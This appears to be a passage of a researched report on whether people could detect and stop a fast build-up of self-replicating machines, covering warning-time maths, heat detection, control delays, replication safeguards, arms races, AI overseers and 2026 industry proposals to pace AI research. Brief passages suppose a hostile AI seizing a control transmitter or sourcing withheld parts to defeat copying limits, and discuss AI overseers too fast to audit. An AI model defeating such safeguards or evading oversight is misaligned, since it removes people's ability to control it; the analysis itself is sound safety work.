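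People may also know something and not pass it on. Nine days passed between the first near-complete genome of the coronavirus and the publication of a sequence. PBS quotes Gostin, a critic of the panel, as saying that it failed to "call out bad actors like China". People who wanted to hide their machines would cause such delays deliberately.

Better monitoring could remove much of the delay that occurs because nobody is looking for a problem, without requiring anyone to think faster. Software helped WHO hear about the COVID-19 outbreak within a day of the local alert. The panel wanted machine learning to help make the whole system of detection and warning almost instant. But faster warnings help little if governments then wait for weeks, as they did in February 2020.

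### Can institutions be made faster?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could force the world to handle new challenges on a timescale "far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". Even if research sped up, people would think, talk and learn at about the same pace, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would in effect be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would also have little chance to learn by trial and error.

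An institution that responds in time may still respond badly because it had to rush. Forethought illustrates the effect of haste with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the speed. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

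The EU's experience supports Forethought's claim about new laws. If technology changed ten times as fast as usual, 63 months would bring more than 50 years of ordinary progress. The SEC's 35 days would bring almost a year of it, which might be tolerable for a change to trading rules.

The main evidence against the claim is that people and machines acted quickly when they already had the authority to act. The futures exchange stopped its market within about a second. Stock-exchange officials agreed to cancel trades the same day, and WHO had an emergency team at work the day after the first report. The officials and WHO still had to think about what to do, but they did not have to negotiate for the right to do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends improving slow institutions before they are needed, which is consistent with this evidence.

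The harm a mistake could do also affects how much authority people are willing to give in advance. A needless five-second pause does little harm, so an exchange can let a computer order one. Declaring an international emergency can disrupt trade and travel, and WHO's committee had no milder option. Smaller, reversible steps would be easier to approve in advance, but they might not be enough against something that grows quickly.

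Rules made in advance also have to suit the next emergency. American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the 1987 crash and first used them in 1997. They then changed the limits, but the new ones were still too high to stop the fall in 2010. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes a larger set of automatic limits that its markets now use, including a two-minute pause if prices move 3.5% within an hour overnight. Exchanges have been able to improve their rules because markets recovered from each crash. They can also enforce a pause at once because every trade passes through their computers, but nobody has comparable control over machines in someone else's laboratory.

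## Could people still oversee a fast build-up?

To stop machines multiplying in a laboratory, people would have to notice them, work out what they were and shut them down before there were too many.

Let *m* be the mass of machines at which people notice the build-up, and *M* the mass at which they can no longer stop it. Getting from *m* to *M* takes log<sub>2</sub>(*M*/*m*) doublings. If each doubling takes *τ*, the time available is

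*T*<sub>available</sub> = *τ* log<sub>2</sub>(*M*/*m*).

People can intervene only if attribution, decision and execution together take less time than this.

Suppose people first notice the machines when they total one kilogram, and can no longer stop them once they total 1,000 tonnes. That millionfold growth takes about 20 doublings. If each doubling takes 100 seconds, people have 33 minutes to respond. They have about four months if each takes six days, which is roughly the rate calculated earlier for machines with a square metre of solar collector per kilogram. These thresholds are illustrative. The real value of *M* would depend on what the machines did and what people had ready to use against them, and even a few kilograms of weapons might be too many to stop.

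| Mass when noticed | Doublings left | At 100 seconds each | At 1,000 seconds each | At 6 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 30 | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 1 kilogram | 20 | 33 minutes | 5.5 hours | 4 months |
| 1 tonne | 10 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 2 months |
| 100 tonnes | 3.3 | 5.5 minutes | 55 minutes | 3 weeks |

Detecting the machines when they total a kilogram instead of a tonne gives people twice as long to respond before the total reaches 1,000 tonnes, which is as useful as making the machines multiply half as fast. The smallest replicator that Freitas considers weighs 1.7 × 10<sup>−18</sup> kilograms, which is 79 doublings short of 1,000 tonnes. Someone who detected the first one as soon as it existed would have only a little over two hours if each doubling took 100 seconds, but almost 16 months if each took six days.

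Ordinary robots need a different calculation, because a large stock already exists and people know about it. Suppose instead that people lose the ability to intervene once the stock has grown tenfold. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 3.3 years if each doubling takes a year. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took about 20% less time than the one before, it would take about 2.6 years. Either period is long enough to develop a vaccine, but shorter than the EU took to write and enforce its rules for general-purpose AI.

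### Would heat reveal the machines?

Freitas argues that fast machines would be easy to find because they would run hot. He wants satellites to watch the Earth's entire surface in infrared for hot spots that develop rapidly. Slower machines could stay cool, but they would need years to do great damage, and people who regularly sampled soil, sea and air could find them in the meantime.

Some algebra shows how much the heat would help. If building each kilogram takes an energy *E*, a mass *m* of machines that doubles every *τ* seconds gives off about *mE*/*τ* watts. Instruments that can pick out a source of *P* watts will therefore detect the machines when their mass reaches

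*m* = *Pτ*/*E*.

The table assumes that *P* is one megawatt, which is only an illustration, and that *E* is 100 megajoules per kilogram.

| Doubling time | Mass when noticed | Time left until 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 kilogram | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 kilograms | 4.6 hours |
| 6 days | about 5 tonnes | 6.5 weeks |

Faster machines would leave people the least time to respond, even though Freitas is right that their heat would reveal them at an earlier stage. Earlier detection gives people only a few more doublings in which to act, while higher speed shortens every doubling. Machines that ran on sunlight might be barely detectable by their heat, since most of the sunlight they collected would have warmed the ground anyway.

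Freitas calculates the warning time for one case, in which machines multiply in the air and darken the sky. He expects existing instruments to detect them at about 1% of the amount needed to block the sunlight completely, which would leave only three and a half hours. (He treats their replication time of 46 minutes as the time in which they multiply by 2.7, so they double about every 32 minutes. If they doubled every 46 minutes, about five hours would remain.) Better versions of the dust monitors used in chip factories might detect the machines at a millionth of that 1%. This millionfold gain in sensitivity would extend the warning only fourfold, to about 14 hours.

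Freitas's paper met objections almost at once on internet mailing lists. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that the 20-month scenario assumes machines that limit global warming to four degrees to avoid notice, but that people would surely notice the loss of New York first. He also questioned the energy figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, because machines trying to stay hidden would save energy where they could, and even green plants use less. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven-month scenario shrinks to about three weeks.

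Robert Bradbury, who had prepared the web version of the paper, replied that existing sensors could find very small hot spots. With enough monitoring, he said, people would know the day anyone released such machines. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, answered that enough monitoring can reveal anything in principle. He imagined someone scattering billions or trillions of machines as dust before any began to multiply. In that case, there might be no single site hot enough to stand out.

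Finney then used Freitas's own formula to count the doublings that would remain once the whole planet had warmed noticeably:

1. To warm the Earth by the four degrees that Freitas considers detectable, the machines would have to give off about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts.
2. To bring the average temperature to the boiling point of water, they would have to give off about 3.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts.
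3. The second figure is 70 times the first, which is only six or seven doublings. At 100 seconds each, these take about ten minutes.

With less rounding, the ratio is closer to 40, which leaves between five and six doublings.

The formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle. By Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere, the air as a whole would need about two weeks, rather than ten minutes, to get that hot. This delay would not help the defenders much, because the machines would have completed their last few doublings long before the air had warmed by the four degrees that would serve as a warning. Satellites that measured the heat radiation directly would give an earlier warning than thermometers.

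McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, doubted that heat would limit the damage in the way Freitas had calculated. Machines could carry heat away from the places where they were still feeding. They could also convert a tenth of the living matter around them and cut up the rest to digest later, which might let the destruction spread ten times as fast. This is a serious gap in Freitas's argument, because what matters to people is when a forest dies, which could happen before the machines have converted all its wood.

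Finney and McCluskey both thought Freitas had confused detecting a threat with stopping it. McCluskey's examples were AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, all of which can do enormous harm after people have noticed them.

### What goes wrong when the controller is slow

Anders Sandberg's *There Is Plenty of Time at the Bottom* uses the term "time compression" for the way computers and automation speed up events. It describes several ways people can lose control as a result. They may be unable to keep track of rapid changes. Fast systems may interact and create risks that none of them has alone. Parts of a system that run at different speeds may also become uncoordinated, as happened in 2010 when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading and other exchanges did not.

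Control engineers have a simple mathematical version of the tracking problem. Suppose that someone wants to hold a growing stock of machines at a fixed level. They measure how far the stock has strayed from that level and apply a correction in proportion. If the correction takes effect only after a delay *D*, the stock has changed by then. It is a standard result that this method can keep the stock steady only if

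*D* < *τ*/ln 2 ≈ 1.44*τ*,

where *τ* is the doubling time without any control. If the delay is longer, no strength of correction will work. A weak correction lets the stock run away, and a strong one overshoots by more each time.

A controller would have to measure, decide and act within 144 seconds if the machines doubled every 100 seconds, but would have about 17 months for robots that doubled every year. A controller who could predict the growth accurately could cope with a longer delay, but any error in the prediction would grow along with the number of machines.

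People control some very fast processes. A four-cylinder car engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute burns fuel about a hundred times a second, and the driver doesn't supervise any of these burns. The driver controls the fuel supply, and engineers decided everything else years earlier. Most proposals for overseeing molecular machines similarly rely on arrangements people would have to make beforehand.

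### Limits on materials and energy

Limiting the power supply could greatly slow a build-up. With unlimited power, machines that can double every 100 seconds and need 100 megajoules for each kilogram they build would grow from one kilogram to 1,000 tonnes in 33 minutes. With one gigawatt, they would need about 28 hours, and with a ten-megawatt industrial connection, almost four months. No likely improvement in detection would give people as much extra time. Electricity companies already meter their large customers and can disconnect them quickly.

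Controls on materials could work in a similar way. If the machines needed an unusual, highly purified chemical, governments could license its makers and track every delivery. A limit on ordinary carbon or hydrogen would be impossible to enforce.

The main objection is that machines could find supplies elsewhere. Freitas thinks the greatest near-term danger might come from fairly simple replicators that consume a single energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. He estimates that the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic would spread the machines along them. He suggests regular monitoring and decontamination.

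How much a power limit slows the machines also depends on their efficiency. If they needed only 10 megajoules per kilogram, the ten-megawatt connection would hold them back for less than 12 days instead of four months. Even at the higher figure, the connection would let them build more than eight tonnes a day, which might be plenty for someone making weapons.

### Machines that cannot copy themselves unaided

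Designers could also leave out something that a machine needs to copy itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a 2004 paper in which Drexler says that molecular manufacturing does not require machines that copy themselves independently. A factory could be highly productive without being able to move about or live off natural resources. He compared such a system to a blacksmith's tools, which a blacksmith can use to make a second set but which do nothing by themselves.

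*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes several ways to do this:

- **Broadcast architecture.** The machines contain no instructions of their own and act only on signals from outside, so they stop when the signals do.
- **Vitamin architecture.** The machines cannot make one or more of their essential parts, so somebody has to supply them.
- **Counters and expiry dates.** A machine disables its own copying after a set time or a set number of copies.

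Limits on copying have to cover both the number of generations and the number of copies each machine makes. If each machine can make only two copies and copying stops after 20 generations, one machine can lead to at most about two million machines. If the designers limit only the generations, each machine can still make any number of copies.

Freitas and Merkle want governments to ban free-living replicators and regulate safer designs according to their risk, much as governments already regulate fireworks and high explosives differently. They oppose banning the whole technology because they think a ban would fail and mainly hold back responsible groups that might develop defences. They quote Glenn Reynolds, who argues that German missiles later fell on London, rather than the reverse, because a British law of 1875 banned private experiments with explosives and rockets. The example is not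 very persuasive, since the German rockets came from a military programme and the law did not prevent the British government from having one.

They concede that someone could still build the dangerous kind. An AI could also defeat some of these safeguards without building anything new. In the broadcast architecture, whoever sends the signals controls the copying, so the design offers no protection if a hostile AI has taken over the transmitter. Withholding a part would be safer, but only until the AI found another supplier or designed a machine to make the part.

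### Automatic defences

If people are too slow to fight the machines, defensive robots might do it for them. Freitas proposes building large numbers of these robots in advance and placing them around the world. They would not need to copy themselves, so they could focus on attacking. Disabling a complex machine also usually takes less time and energy than building one.

He gives a condition for the defenders to hold their own. If a defender takes a time *d* to find and disable one replicator, and each replicator copies itself in a time *τ*, then the two masses must satisfy

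*M*<sub>defenders</sub> ≥ (*d*/*τ*) × *M*<sub>replicators</sub>.

If *d* is 10 seconds and *τ* is 100 seconds, one tonne of defenders can hold ten tonnes of replicators steady. If there are already 20 tonnes of replicators when the defenders arrive, the replicators keep growing, and after another ten doublings it would take about a thousand times as many defenders to hold them. The defenders therefore have to be nearby, and whoever sends them has to act early.

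Freitas's plan for clearing the air of sunlight-blocking dust shows the scale of such a defence. Defensive robots would spread a fine net over the whole Earth and sink through the atmosphere with it. Launching them would take an 88-kilogram load at each of a million sites, roughly one per town. One sweep would take about 24 hours, much longer than the three and a half hours' warning, but Freitas argues that the defenders could catch up because the dust would stop multiplying exponentially once it had blocked the sunlight. He also mentions filtering the air in about 15 minutes, but this would take 10,000 times as much netting, or about 44 million tonnes.

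Freitas imagines about 10<sup>21</sup> microscopic robots protecting plants and animals by inspecting each of their cells about once a year. Finney objected that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attackers in Freitas's paper are less efficient than green plants. The attackers could therefore exist long before the defenders.

The defences could also be dangerous. The computer scientist Bill Joy, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, called a worldwide shield of this kind "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". One danger is false alarms. If an automatic system inspected a million laboratories and workshops every day, raised a false alarm in one inspection out of 100,000, and acted without waiting for a person, it would shut down ten innocent businesses a day. In nature there would be many more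 things to mistake for a replicator, including spores, bacteria, plankton and dust.

### AI overseers

An AI overseer could tell dangerous machines from harmless ones better than a simple alarm could, and it could work as fast as the machines it watched. People would set its goals and the limits of its authority in advance. They might let it shut off a factory's power by itself, for example, but require it to get permission before doing anything that could injure someone.

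It would be hard to know whether the overseer was reliable. People would use it because they could not follow events themselves, so they could not check each of its decisions in time. They could examine a sample afterwards, but they would learn little from it about rare mistakes. If inspectors reviewed 300 decisions and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident only that the error rate was below about 1%. At a million decisions a second, that would allow up to 10,000 errors a second.

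The overseer might also share a weakness with the AI it watches, particularly if the same company trained both in similar ways. Sandberg adds that fast decisions are not necessarily better, because they may be based on very little data.

### Arms races and crises

Most of these defences assume that governments would be on the same side. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, thought they were more likely to use molecular manufacturing against each other. He took two ideas from Cold War strategy: an arms race is unstable if getting ahead brings a large advantage, because each side has a reason to speed up, and a crisis is unstable if striking first does, because each side has a reason not to wait.

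Self-copying machines would make arms races unstable in this sense. If two countries' machines multiply equally fast, a head start of *t* gives one of them an advantage of

2<sup>*t*/*τ*</sup>

to one. Gubrud suggested a replication time of perhaps 15 minutes. At that rate, starting an hour earlier would give a country 16 times as many weapons as its rival, and he thought that even a few times as many might be enough for a successful surprise attack. With robots that doubled every year, a head start of six months would give an advantage of only 1.4 to one.

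The race would slow when both sides ran short of materials and energy, which Gubrud thought could happen within hours. After that, a head start would give a side only the extra hours of production, rather than a multiple of its rival's forces. But he expected the danger of a first strike to grow. The two sides' weapons would mingle in the oceans and in orbit, and as their numbers grew, each weapon would be closer to an enemy one. A side that attacked everywhere at once could do great damage before any order to retaliate arrived.

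In a fast build-up, diplomats and intelligence agencies might be unable to keep up with new weapons, and governments that feared falling behind would have a reason to remove any safeguard that slowed them down. Gubrud warned that factories run entirely by advanced AI could create much the same problem without molecular machines, though more slowly.

He did not rule out arms control. Countries could promise not to build up large stocks and let each other monitor their territory. The monitoring would have to be continuous, because if a treaty allowed each country one kilogram of machines that doubled every 15 minutes, a country that broke it could have 1,000 tonnes in five hours, supplies permitting.

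The arrangement might also fail just when people needed it, because countries threatening each other in a crisis would probably stop the monitoring. Gubrud therefore wanted governments to agree to the arrangement in peacetime, but noted that the public presses for arms control mainly when it fears war.

Gubrud's calculations assume that each side has machines that can multiply in minutes, which remains unproven. His argument about incentives requires only that a technology reward a short head start, which will make governments reluctant to pause and check what they are doing.

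### Slowing AI development

Treaties, sensors and defences all take years to prepare. One way to gain that time would be to slow down the AI systems that might design the machines. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They wrote that society might need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

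*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the state of the art before using it to help make later models more capable.

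Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the US Congress to impose rules on every leading developer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he would require risk assessments before each training run, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. The article's Chinese edition, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, adds that he proposed a legal waiting period, initially about 60 to 90 days, that a regulator could extend.

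A fixed waiting period has more effect as research speeds up. Suppose each new model takes 90 days to develop with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait would stretch this to 104 days. If AI cut the development time to one day, the same wait would stretch it to 15 days. However fast the research became, each generation would still take at least 14 days. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

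Fourteen days is longer than the nine days it took to trace the attack on Hugging Face, but much shorter than the 35 days American regulators needed to approve a new trading pause. Sixty to 90 days would be enough to make that kind of decision, but not to write a new law.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a ceiling on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate suitable safeguards before raising it. They suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult. Perplexity would also be a very indirect measure of whether a model could design a molecular machine.

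Enforcement is the main weakness of these plans. OpenAI did not explain what the government would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News. Amodei left it to regulators to decide which models the law should cover. Competitors that agreed among themselves to slow down might break the laws against cartels, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. An American law could solve that problem, but it would not bind developers in other countries.

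Some critics distrust the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of trying to shape regulation to suit itself. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while people are arguing about AI in public. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, but AI developers would buy fewer of his company's chips if they slowed down.

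Anthropic's waiting period also would not stop a new model from working on molecular machines, because it restricts only research meant to make later models more capable. If Yudkowsky were right that a sufficiently advanced AI could get the first machines working in about a week, the 14 days would help only if Anthropic used them to test for that ability and kept the model away from laboratories until the tests were done.
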